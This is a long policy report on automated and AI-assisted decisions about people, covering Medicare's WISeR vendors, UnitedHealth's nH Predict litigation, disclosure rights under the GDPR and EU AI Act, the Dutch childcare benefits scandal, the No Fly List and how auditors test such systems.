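KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* points out that prior authorisation does not address prices, and CMS has separately standardised what it pays for skin substitutes. Prices do affect the vendors' incentives, however. A quarter of the 2024 average of $21,200 is $5,300, so one refused skin substitute would have been worth several refused injections to a vendor.

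#### The first year

HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a research letter in which Neprash and Barnett used more than 310 million patient records to compare the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Between January and June 2026, steroid injections fell by 15 percent relative to other states, and the other services by 19.5 percent. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

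Some of that fall probably came from doctors who stopped submitting requests. Medicare keeps the whole saving in those cases, because a vendor earns money only when it refuses a request or claim. CMS requires the vendors to teach doctors what Medicare covers, but a vendor that taught them well would receive fewer requests it could refuse.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records and has published many of them. EFF found that two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix Health, which covers Washington, refused more than it approved. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI* puts Virtix's approval rate at 47 percent. The records don't show how many refusals were wrong. Payment terms can't fully explain the vendors' behaviour, since all six work under the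 same ones. About a month before the launch, the Ohio vendor, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request until the software was ready, although approvals earn the company nothing.

The best-documented harm was delay. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that CMS wrote to four of the six vendors between January and March about backlogs, missing letters and questionable patterns of denial. New Jersey's vendor, Genzeon, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, though its agreement allowed only three. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone. The hospitals hired extra staff for the paperwork, a cost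 not counted in the savings on which CMS bases the vendors' pay.

WISeR is still running. In May GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. A House committee approved a ban on funding it, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that kept WISeR going expires on 11 December 2026.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

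An insurer that owns its tool keeps a much larger share than a vendor's 25 percent. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to traditional Medicare. The government pays them a largely fixed amount per member, so an insurer keeps whatever it doesn't spend on care. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, bought naviHealth for about $2.5 billion. NaviHealth's tool nH Predict compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital.

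Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and others sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used a tool called nH Predict to override doctors. UnitedHealth says the tool helps staff and families plan care and does not decide coverage.

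Reports of the case often mix allegations with figures from other sources. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* makes it possible to separate them:

| Figure | Status |
|---|---|
| Patients won about 90% of appeals | Plaintiffs' allegation |
| About 0.2% of patients appealed | Plaintiffs' allegation |
| Staff had a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length | From reported internal naviHealth documents; not tested at trial |
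| Insurers reversed 97% of appealed denials of nursing care that naviHealth had handled | Federal investigators' finding; does not isolate nH Predict |
| Patients appealed about 12% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals | All Medicare Advantage insurers, 2023 |

The alleged 90 percent figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, but headlines have called it an "error rate." If UnitedHealth had denied care to 100,000 people, the alleged rates of appeal and reversal would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. People with strong cases probably appeal more often, so the overall error rate could be much lower than 90 percent, but even then many people would wrongly go without care.

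When *s* is 100 percent, the formula gives an insurer's own gain from a wrong denial. The insurer keeps on average 99.8 percent of the value at the alleged rates and about 90 percent at the industry-wide rates. Appeals alone therefore provide little deterrence, even if the plaintiffs' figures are wrong.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim allowed claims that UnitedHealth broke its contractual promises about how it makes coverage decisions to proceed. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to disclose how it built nH Predict, whether it meant the tool to replace doctors, and what savings it expected from buying naviHealth. Disclosure of the expected savings could provide evidence of the company's gain, which an analysis of who benefits normally has to estimate. By late September the case was moving towards a decision on whether the plaintiffs can represent a larger class, and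 no court had ruled on whether the tool caused wrongful denials. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit. In a separate case about an automated tool at the insurer Cigna, the plaintiffs asked in October to represent 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

### When affected people gain

WISeR's vendors say that patients gain from faster approvals. In the KFF Health News article *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, the chief executive of Humata Health, the Oklahoma vendor, says that its system gives an "immediate yes" in 88 percent of the cases where the clinical data support one. This figure leaves out the requests that the company considers unsupported, which would include any wrong denials.

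Better evidence of a gain comes from hiring. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs at a recruitment company to an interview with a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or their choice of the two. In every group human recruiters assessed the interviews and decided whom to hire, so the AI only prepared the decision. Applicants in the AI group were 12 percent more likely to receive an offer, 18 percent more likely to start work, and 17 percent more likely to still be employed after 30 days. The transcripts show that the AI interviews drew out more information relevant to the job, which may explain these results. Applicants in the AI group rated the experience about as highly as the others did, and 78 percent of those with a choice picked the AI.

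The researchers also followed applicants past the hiring decision, which helps show whether the extra offers went to bad hires. Job starts and 30-day employment rose by similar amounts, suggesting that the extra recruits stayed about as long as the others.

The gain may be smaller for applicants as a whole. If the number of vacancies is fixed, every extra offer to someone the AI interviewed is one fewer for someone else. This is less of a problem in the trial of JudgeGPT in Pakistan, where courts resolved more cases in total, so litigants waiting for a judgment could gain without delaying others.

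### Data and market position

Besides its fee, a vendor gains information about doctors, patients and the payer's rules from every request it reviews, and each successful resubmission shows it a case it got wrong the first time. These gains don't depend on whether it approves or denies requests. They encourage it to seek more cases and a wider range of services, and may lead it to accept a low fee. A rival to nH Predict would need something like its six million patient records to offer insurers a comparable tool. Contracts can limit these gains by restricting what a vendor may do with the data.

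Winning an early contract can be worth more than the first year's fees. According to EFF, 66 companies applied to WISeR and CMS chose six. Each has a whole state to itself, so a doctor who finds one vendor slow can't switch to another. CMS has said it may add services, regions and companies, and a planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possibilities. The first six would compete for that work with experience working in Medicare that the other 60 applicants lack.

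Some of these companies may also profit from both sides of a dispute. The media outlet More Perfect Union investigated Virtix and concluded that it is in practice the same business as CorroHealth, which sells billing services to insurers and to the hospitals and doctors who claim from them. None of the companies responded to its questions. Subsidiaries of UnitedHealth have filed patents for software that could write a request for treatment, refuse it, appeal against the refusal and review the appeal. The patents don't show that anyone has built or used such a system. If one company did run all four stages, it could earn money at each, and the patient would have no independent record of why the request had failed.

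## How people learn that a system is being used on them

When an AI system prepares a decision, the person affected usually learns of the decision from a letter, which may not mention software. Oran, the Rotterdam claimant whom investigators accused of fraud, did not see his scores until three years after his letter.

### Four things a person can know

A person can do different things depending on whether she knows that a system exists, that an organisation used it in her case, what it produced about her, or why it produced that.

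| What she knows | Example from Rotterdam | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The city ranks welfare recipients with a fraud model | Ask whether the city ranked her, or press the council to drop the model |
| Use | The city re-examined her because the model ranked her high | Ask for her score, or object to the selection |
| Output | Her score was 0.643, which counted as high risk | Compare it with her circumstances |
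| Reasons | Having no plan for finding work raised the score | Correct a wrong entry, or argue that the factor is unfair |

People who know only that a system exists can wrongly conclude that it was used on them. Oran's file showed that the city had picked him because it was checking single men that year. If he had only read about the fraud model in a newspaper, he might have blamed it.

People can ask a lender for their score and an explanation of it only if they know that the lender used one. In practice, they cannot use a right to contest a system's output unless the organisation tells them, without being asked, that it has the system and used it. They also need to know in time. Dutch law normally gives people six weeks to object to a decision, so a score disclosed three years later is of little use.

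Oran did clear his name without knowing his scores beforehand, and people can often overturn a bad decision by disputing its facts. This is harder when the error is in the material prepared for the decision. An asylum seeker whose summary left out her brother's arrest will be refused on the grounds that her account lacks detail. Not knowing that the official worked from a summary, she may spend her appeal adding detail to a transcript that was already complete. The 9,600 applicants hidden by the CV shortlister have even less to go on, because a one-line rejection contains no reasoning to dispute.

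### The EU database

The AI Act obliges the European Commission to run a database of AI systems for the sensitive uses the Act lists. The European Commission's *Article 71*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires most of the database to be public, easy to navigate and machine-readable. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* requires the provider of a high-risk system to enter the system's name, purpose, data, basic operating logic and the countries where it is available. A public authority that uses the system adds its own entry, with summaries of its assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and data protection.

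Private employers, banks and insurers don't have to register their use of these systems unless they act for a public authority. A job applicant could therefore look up a CV ranker and learn that it is sold in Ireland, but not whether the company that rejected her uses it.

Providers that rely on an Article 6(3) exemption, such as the one for preparatory tasks, must also register, but on a shorter form. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) included abolishing this duty among its measures to cut administrative costs. It estimated that the whole package would save between €297 million and €433 million, but its main estimate gave no separate figure for registration. *A view from Brussels*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that industry largely welcomed the idea, while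 civil society groups and some legislators warned of an enforcement loophole.

Parliament and the Council kept the registration duty, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted when they reached their deal. But Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 removed two of the nine points on the form. Statewatch's *Annex II* reproduces the earlier wording. Point 7 required "a short summary of the grounds" for considering the system not high-risk, and point 9 required the EU countries where it was available. Here is how an entry for an invented summarising tool might look, leaving out the contact details in points 1 to 3:

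| Point | Hypothetical entry | Now |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Name | CaseBrief 3 | Required |
| 5. Intended purpose | Summarises case files for benefits staff | Required |
| 6. Exemption relied on | Article 6(3)(d), preparatory task | Required |
| 7. Grounds | Summaries are neutral, and staff read the relevant documents before deciding | Deleted |
| 8. Status | In service | Required |
| 9. Countries | Austria, Netherlands | Deleted |

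Point 7 is the line an outsider could have tested. A claimants' group in Vienna might know from its own cases that staff never open the documents, and could have told the regulator that the stated grounds were wrong. On the current form, the group would see the letter (d) but not know whether anyone in Austria used the tool. Agencies that use exempt systems don't register them either, so no other entry supplies the missing information.

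Losing these summaries may matter little in practice, since providers would have written them themselves and could have kept them bland. The change also seems to save providers little work, because they must still write out a full assessment and show it to a national authority on request. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", and justify the shorter form by the lower risk of exempt systems. Regulators can still get the reasons by asking, but the public has less information with which to prompt them to ask.

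The EU database of high-risk AI systems does not exist yet. Henning (2026) reported in July, in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, that the Commission had postponed its launch until the second half of 2027. The duty to register was not postponed. The July regulation delayed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but the registration article is in Section 5 and formally applies from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*. The rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in Section 1 and apply only from December 2027. Providers thus seem to have a duty to register before the database exists and before the rules defining high-risk systems apply.

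The finished database will have a secure, non-public section. Under *Article 49*, providers and authorities register high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control there. These entries leave out the description of data and operating logic, and only the Commission and certain national authorities may read them. A system that assesses the credibility of asylum claims would belong in this section. Once the relevant duty starts, the agency using it would still have to tell applicants about it, but they could not look it up in the database.

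### National registers

Several governments already publish lists of their own systems. The totals are hard to compare because the registers cover different things.

The British government publishes records of the algorithmic tools that public bodies use, under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Its *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them from the previous 12 months. By April 2026 there were 125, according to the OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI*. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, an unofficial collection, had 136 records from 73 public bodies in August. According to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, the standard is mandatory for government departments and for public bodies that serve or deal directly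 with the public. It is only recommended for other public bodies, so the lack of a record from a local council is very weak evidence that the council uses no such tools.

Canada launched a federal register in November 2025 that listed more than 400 systems from 42 institutions, including internal tools that make no decisions about people. American federal agencies have published yearly inventories since a 2020 executive order. The 2024 edition listed more than 1,700 uses when it first appeared, and agencies classed 227 of them as affecting people's rights or safety. The defence department and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

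In a survey published in October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations what AI they had, and they reported 433 systems. About 5 percent of these were in the public Algorithm Register, which had been open for nearly two years. Many of the 433 were experiments or internal tools, and the register has grown since, but a citizen could not have concluded that an unlisted system did not exist.

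### The Australian review

*Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, published by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) in January 2026, starts with the law. Since 2001, Australian statutes have given agencies power to let a "computer program" make decisions, and the OAIC found 64 statutes with such provisions, covering 23 agencies. Its staff then looked for evidence of automated decision making as a member of the public might, by searching each agency's website, reading its statement on AI, and looking elsewhere if the agency's own pages gave none.

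| Result | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Disclosed that it uses automated decision-making | 4 |
| Mentioned it without confirming use | 9 |
| Did not mention it | 10 |
| Total | 23 |

The figure of 4 in 23 measures how often an outsider could get a clear answer, and does not mean that the other 19 agencies were hiding something. An agency may have the power to automate without using it, and the reviewers did not ask the agencies whether they used it. They found outside evidence of undisclosed use at only two agencies, although their agency-by-agency results seem to mark three. Most Australian automation also consists of simple calculations under fixed rules.

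None of the 23 agencies had published a policy on automated decisions, and the four that disclosed their use did not explain how it worked in practice. One agency said it used no AI in decisions without human oversight, but the reviewers found from other documents that its online portal calculated fees automatically. The agency's statement was probably accurate, since a fee calculator need not be AI, but it would have given readers the wrong impression.

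Australia's Freedom of Information Act partly enforces the duty to publish. Under section 10, an agency must not disadvantage a person by applying an unpublished rule if that person could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage by knowing about the rule. This might help someone who missed an unpublished filing requirement, but it would rarely help a person with a high fraud score, because she would have to show what she would have done differently.

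The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner has drafted guidelines telling agencies to publish their use of automation. The Law Council of Australia's *Consultation on Part 13 of the FOI Guidelines* supports the draft, which also covers generative AI that only assists with an agency's work. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will separately require organisations to describe in their privacy policies any program that does something "substantially and directly related" to making a significant decision. That wording covers some systems that only prepare decisions. People who read a privacy policy can learn that an organisation has such a system, but not whether it was used on them.

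### Notice and explanation under the GDPR

The GDPR is more useful than a register for learning about one's own case. Anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds on them, and the EU's data protection authorities take this to include scores and other inferences. The organisation has a month to answer, or three if the request is complex. The right applies whether a person or a system made the decision, so a claimant can get her fraud score even if an official reviewed her file at length.

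Whether people receive notice and reasons depends heavily on whether a system prepares a decision or makes it. An organisation that makes solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR must tell people so without being asked, and must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Where a person makes the decision, the organisation must still give general information about how it uses personal data, but it has no equally clear duty to explain a score. The SCHUFA judgment brought some scores under Article 22 by treating a score as a decision where lenders rely on it heavily.

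The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what counts as an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the assessment worked, she received information suggesting that her credit was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough, but the enforcement authority declined to act, and CK went back to court.

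The CJEU held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data to reach that result. The company could not meet this duty by giving her a complex formula or a description of every computing step, because an ordinary person could not follow either. Telling her how far different data about her would have changed the outcome might be enough.

Rotterdam's 500 decision trees would fail that test. A short statement might pass, such as "Your score was 0.643. With a plan for finding work on file, it would have been lower by this much." Ceelie got something close to this by typing her details into the journalists' reconstruction. But changing one fact at a time can miss the effects of combinations, and the organisation chooses which changes to report, so it could mention the work plan and leave out gender.

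The company had also invoked trade secrets. Austrian law generally let a business refuse access if disclosure would reveal one, but the court rejected such a general rule. Secrecy can still limit what the person sees, but a regulator or court now decides how much in each case.

### Notice and explanation under the AI Act

Article 26(11) of the AI Act covers a gap that the GDPR leaves when humans make the decisions. A deployer must inform people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make decisions about them or to "assist in making decisions". A bank whose staff approve every loan would have to tell applicants about the system that scored them. The article does not require the bank to disclose the score or the reasons for it.

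Article 86 also lets people ask for an explanation of a decision that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A job applicant could learn that the ranking determined which CVs the recruiter opened, which is often more useful than knowing the ranking formula. But an explanation of the system's role need not include the reasons for her rank.

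Both rights apply only to systems classified as high-risk. Someone whose file went through an exempt summariser gets neither, even if the summary left out the decisive fact. Article 26(11) applies from 2 December 2027, but Article 86 formally took effect in August 2026 because the July regulation did not postpone it. Until the classification rules start, however, a deployer can argue that no system yet legally counts as high-risk. A person who wants an explanation before then should probably rely on the GDPR.

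Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers technology that "assists or replaces" human judgement in administrative decisions. A provider therefore gains less by calling its tool an assistant than it would under rules that treat the two kinds of tool differently. Departments must give more notice when a system's likely impact is greater.

### Eightfold and hidden reports on job applicants

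Two job seekers in the United States, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, are trying to use a 1970 law to get notice when such systems are used on them. In January 2026 they sued the hiring software company Eightfold AI in a California court. They allege that it collected information about applicants from social media and other sources outside their applications, and gave employers a score from 0 to 5 for how well each applicant would suit the job. They say they never saw these reports and had no chance to correct them. Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses data that candidates chose to share or that its customers supplied.

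The Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates companies that assemble or evaluate information about people to sell reports used in decisions on credit, insurance or jobs. If it applies, the steps are these:

1. The employer tells the applicant in a separate document that it may obtain a report, and gets her written permission.
2. The reporting company follows reasonable procedures to make the report as accurate as possible.
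3. Before rejecting her because of the report, the employer gives her a copy and a summary of her rights.
4. She can dispute errors, and the company must investigate.

An applicant would learn that the report exists, that it is being used and what it contains while she could still change the result. This holds even though a recruiter makes the final decision, because the Act regulates the report and the people who use it. No other law described here gives as much to people assessed by a system that prepares decisions.

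The case against Eightfold depends on whether the company produces reports or sells a tool with which employers analyse their own applicants. Eightfold looks more like a credit bureau if it adds outside data and draws its own conclusions about people than if it only sorts CVs that the employer already holds. In 2024 guidance, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees the Fair Credit Reporting Act, said that the Act could cover algorithmic scores for workers. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, so the plaintiffs have to rely on the statute itself.

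Winning would not help every applicant. The Act would probably not apply to an employer that built its own ranker, because no outside company would be supplying a report. Employers might also dispute whether placing someone 5,000th on a list amounts to rejecting her because of a report. If it does, the hypothetical recruiter with 10,000 applicants would need to send copies to thousands of people before closing the job. That would add work, although the recruiter could presumably automate the emails.

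### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays part of working parents' childcare costs and can cover most of the bill for low earners. For years the tax authority paid the money in advance and checked entitlement afterwards. In 2013 news reports revealed that criminals had brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands to register briefly and claim benefits. Politicians demanded tougher checks, and the authority built several systems for finding fraud.

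The Dutch tax authority used a risk model that scored applications for childcare benefit between 0 and 1. Staff reviewed the applications that scored highest but could not see the reasons for the scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Parents could also lose payments for reasons unrelated to their score. A special team investigated childminding agencies that it suspected of fraud, then stopped payments to the parents who used them. In 2014 it did this to hundreds of families linked to one agency in Eindhoven.

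The authority could reclaim a whole year's benefit for a small fault, such as leaving out a document or failing to prove that the parent had paid her full share of the costs. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this approach until October 2019. Staff also labelled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and a parent with that label could not get a normal payment plan.

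Parents knew about the debt, but they mostly did not know how the authority had selected them, what it had recorded about them or which document it thought was missing. The national ombudsman reported in 2017 that the authority had been disproportionately harsh to 232 of the Eindhoven families. In March of that year Sandra Palmen, an internal legal adviser, advised the authority to compensate parents, but her memo did not become public until October 2020. Officials blacked out much of the text in the files that parents obtained in December 2019. The authority admitted in May 2020 that it had singled out about 11,000 people for extra checks partly because they had a second nationality.

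A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The model did not select all of them, and the strict repayment rule harmed parents however their files had been selected, but secrecy made the harm from both worse. A parent who had known that her nationality counted against her could have complained of discrimination years before journalists and members of parliament raised it.

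#### The FSV blacklist

The same authority also kept a list of people it suspected of fraud, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV, "fraud signalling facility"). The FSV was a database rather than a predictive model, but staff also used it to prepare decisions, consulting it when they handled tax returns and requests for payment plans. It ran from November 2013 to February 2020 and contained about 270,000 names. Some people were on it because of a tip or an enquiry from another agency that nobody had followed up.

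The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €3.7 million for the list in April 2022, finding that the list had no legal basis, that entries were wrong or out of date, and that thousands of employees could see it. The tax authority had instructed staff to judge the risk of fraud partly by nationality and appearance. The people listed did not know they were on it, so someone whom the tax office refused a payment plan could dispute the refusal but could not argue that her entry was false.

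The list ended when journalists reported on it, and the tax authority began writing to the people on it in 2021. So for more than six years, only staff could check an entry against the facts, and they had little reason to do so.

### The No Fly List

American security agencies had a stronger reason for secrecy, but courts made them give some of it up. The No Fly List bars people from flights to, from or within the United States. Agencies nominate people, and an FBI-run centre keeps the list. In 2016 it held about 81,000 names, fewer than 1,000 of them Americans. The list is not an AI system either, because officials choose the names, but airline staff act on an output they cannot examine.

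Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, learned that she was on the US no-fly list in January 2005, when police at San Francisco airport handcuffed her. An FBI agent had misread a form and ticked the wrong boxes. She sued, and for years the government resisted disclosing even whether she was on the list. The agent's mistake came out shortly before the trial in December 2013, and a review of the file alone would have found only a completed form.

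At that time the government answered complaints with letters that neither confirmed nor denied that someone was on the list. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge in Oregon held that this violated due process. The government replaced the letters in 2015. An American citizen or permanent resident refused boarding can now follow this procedure:

1. She applies to the Department of Homeland Security's redress programme.
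2. If she is on the list, the department tells her so and lets her ask for more.
3. A second letter gives the criterion she met and, where security allows, an unclassified summary of the reasons.
4. She can respond, and the head of the Transportation Security Administration decides in writing whether to keep her on the list. She can challenge that decision in court.

In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), an appeals court upheld the new procedure for challenging a place on the No Fly List. Some people receive only part of the reasons for their listing, and foreigners get no confirmation that they are listed. Confirmation poses a limited security risk because it comes after the airline has turned the passenger away, when she already has good reason to suspect that she is on the list. It tells a real terrorist little but lets an innocent person start a challenge.

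### Whether disclosure lets people game the system

Agencies often defend secrecy by arguing that people who know how a system works will change their behaviour to escape it. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* accepts a risk of "gaming" as a reason to withhold information. The Dutch government gave the same reason for refusing to publish the risk model of SyRI, a system that combined records from several agencies to find possible benefit and tax fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, partly because outsiders could not verify how the system worked and the people it flagged received no notice.

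The argument is sound in some cases, and a rough calculation shows which. Suppose that a person can fake a factor in the model at cost *c*, and that doing so lowers her chance of an investigation by Δ*p*. If an investigation would cost her *L*, faking pays when

Δp × L > c.

Suppose the factor lowers the chance of an investigation by 20 percentage points. An investigation would cost a rule-breaker €5,000 in repayments and fines, and an honest claimant €300 in lost time and worry. Faking the factor is then worth €1,000 to the rule-breaker and €60 to the honest claimant.

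| Cost of faking the factor | Who fakes it | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| €30 | Both | The factor no longer separates them |
| €200 | Only the rule-breaker | The factor points at honest people |
| €2,000 | Neither | None |

The case in the middle row is the worst for the agency and for honest claimants, because honest claimants become the only people who still have the suspicious trait. An agency that fears this has a good reason not to publish that factor. But many of Rotterdam's factors would fall in the bottom row. A claimant cannot change her age and is unlikely to move to another neighbourhood to avoid an interview, so concealing such factors mainly protected the city from criticism.

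Some of the changes people make when they know the rules are welcome. Fair Isaac, which makes the FICO credit score, publishes approximate weights for its main ingredients, including 35 percent for payment history. Lenders still use the score, because a person who pays her bills on time to raise it is doing what they want. Some gaming does occur. Companies have sold strangers a place on the account of someone with a good record, and Fair Isaac had to adapt its formula. Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight found stronger evidence of gaming in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). They paid people in Kenya according to rules applied to their phone use, and participants changed their habits to earn more. The researchers then built rules that accounted for such changes, and these worked better than ordinary ones when people knew the rules.

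In Xu's simulations, applicants who wrote their CVs with the same language model the employer used were much more likely to be shortlisted. Applicants can easily switch models, so an employer that named its model would reward those who read the notice carefully, without improving the quality of its hires. It could still tell applicants that software ranks their CVs without naming the model.

The risk that people will game a system is an argument for withholding the reasons behind its results, and sometimes the results themselves, since a person who could see her score after every small change could work out the formula. It is hardly an argument for hiding that the system exists or was used on someone, because telling a person that a model ranked her does not reveal which factor to fake. A suspect who learns of an investigation may destroy evidence or move money, but that risk only justifies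 delaying notice until the investigation ends.

### Delayed and indirect disclosure

American wiretap law avoids tipping off targets by letting notice wait until the surveillance ends. The judge must normally have the target notified within 90 days after that, but can postpone the notice for good cause. A welfare office could likewise wait until it closes a case, then state in the closing letter that a model had selected the person and what score it gave. The office would also need a deadline for sending this notice, or it could delay it by keeping inconvenient cases open. In Ceelie's case, the letter would have arrived a little over five months after the questions began, when the city no longer had anything to protect by staying silent.

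When even late notice would do harm, an independent body can investigate on the person's behalf. The EU's directive on police data lets national laws delay, restrict or omit information to people, and the AI Act applies the same rules to notice of high-risk systems used in law enforcement. But if the police refuse to give a person information, she can ask the data protection authority to check whether the police are handling her data lawfully. The authority must at least tell her that it has made the checks. The CJEU ruled in 2023 that she can challenge that answer in court, since otherwise the authority's bare confirmation would be final.

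Indirect access works only as well as the regulator doing the checking. The regulator can confirm that an agency had a legal basis to hold an entry, but it may not know, as the person would, that the entry confuses her with her sister. The regulator also acts only if someone asks, so people still need to know that the police use such systems. Similarly, officials who can read the closed section of the EU database can find every registered border system, but they will not know which traveller to ask about it.

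An agency can also publish most of a record and withhold the factors that are easy to fake. The US tax agency acknowledges that it scores returns to choose which to audit, but keeps the formula secret. Random checks reduce the need for secrecy, because a person who fakes every known factor still faces some chance of a check. Rotterdam, which by 2023 was choosing people to check at random, could publish its whole selection method without helping anyone avoid a check.

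## What auditors are given access to, and how they test the system

To test whether hiring software ranks women below equally qualified men, an auditor needs hundreds of cases and some way of finding out which applicants were good. The auditor usually has to get both from the organisations under audit. A rejected applicant who obtains her own score can check it against her CV, but she can't detect such a bias from one case.

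### Levels of access

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, distinguish an audit from auditability, which is whether a system and the organisation around it make an audit possible. Auditability depends on records as much as on software, because auditors can't examine logs that the deployer didn't keep. A system can be auditable even if people can't understand its model. For example, an auditor can count how often a ranking model rejects women without knowing why.

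The table lists what an auditor might obtain, using the hypothetical tool that shows a recruiter 400 of 10,000 applicants.

| Access | For the CV shortlister | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The vendor's instructions and test reports | What did the provider intend, and what did it check? |
| Outputs | Which applicants the tool shows and hides | Does it select one group less often? |
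| Scores | Every applicant's number | Who just missed the cut-off, and whom would a different cut-off include? |
| Internals | The model file and code | Which facts raise or lower a score, and by how much? |
| Training data | Past CVs and hiring results | Did the model learn from a skewed sample or bad labels? |
| Logs | Software versions, and the files the recruiter opened | Did a person look at this CV, and which version ranked it? |
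| Human decisions | Whom the recruiter chose, with and without the tool | Did the output change her decision? |

Auditors call access to outputs alone "black-box" and access to internals "white-box". With systems that prepare decisions, white-box auditors often can't answer every question that black-box auditors can, because different organisations hold different parts of the system. Even if a vendor opened its model completely, the auditor wouldn't know whether officials follow its output. To measure the output's influence, she needs data on decisions that people made with and without it, which the model file doesn't contain.

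Documents are the easiest thing to give auditors, but they go out of date. The Dutch Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, Amsterdam's abandoned welfare model, states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judges applications better than staff do. The city wrote this before the pilot, which found otherwise. The entry, last changed in September 2025, correctly lists the model as out of use but still contains both claims.

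### What deeper access adds

Companies resist giving auditors access to their models, so it matters how much worse audits are without it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures this by simulating thousands of audits, varying how far into the model the auditor can see, how many queries she can make and how much computing capacity she has.

Their first experiment concerned group gaps. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, which are models that sort cases into two classes. Each took five numbers about an invented person, one of them marking which of two groups the person belonged to, and passed them through three "hidden layers" of intermediate calculations. The last layer produced a raw score, and the score produced a yes or no. The gap is the difference between the average predictions for the two groups:

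gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|.

If a classifier gives a positive result for 60 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other, the gap is 0.15. The researchers adjusted the training so that some classifiers had large gaps and others small ones.

The simulated auditor was itself a neural network, which the researchers call a probe. It received between 4 and 100 queries with the classifier's answers and estimated the gap. The researchers trained it on 1,155 classifiers whose true gaps they had measured, then tested it on 253 others. They scored it by mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimated and true gaps.

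| What the auditor got more of | Fall in mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Queries per estimate, from 4 to 100 (for probes of at least 10,000 parameters) | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Computing capacity, from 500 to 200,000 parameters | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Access, from yes-or-no answers to all three hidden layers | 0.01 to 0.03 |

An auditor can measure the gap between two groups' average outputs from the outputs alone, but her estimate will be imprecise if she has seen too few of them. Suppose a system approves about half of each group, and she simply counts approvals. With two people from each group, her measured gap will typically be off by about 0.5, which makes it useless. With 50 from each group the typical error is 0.10, and with 1,000 it is about 0.02. Inspecting the inside of the model doesn't reduce these errors.

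The second experiment gave nearly the opposite result. A dishonest developer receives a query about one person and returns the model's answer for someone else. As the substitute, the researchers picked the most similar person who got the opposite answer from the model with about the same confidence. The probe had to tell honest answers from falsified ones across 1,500 classifiers.

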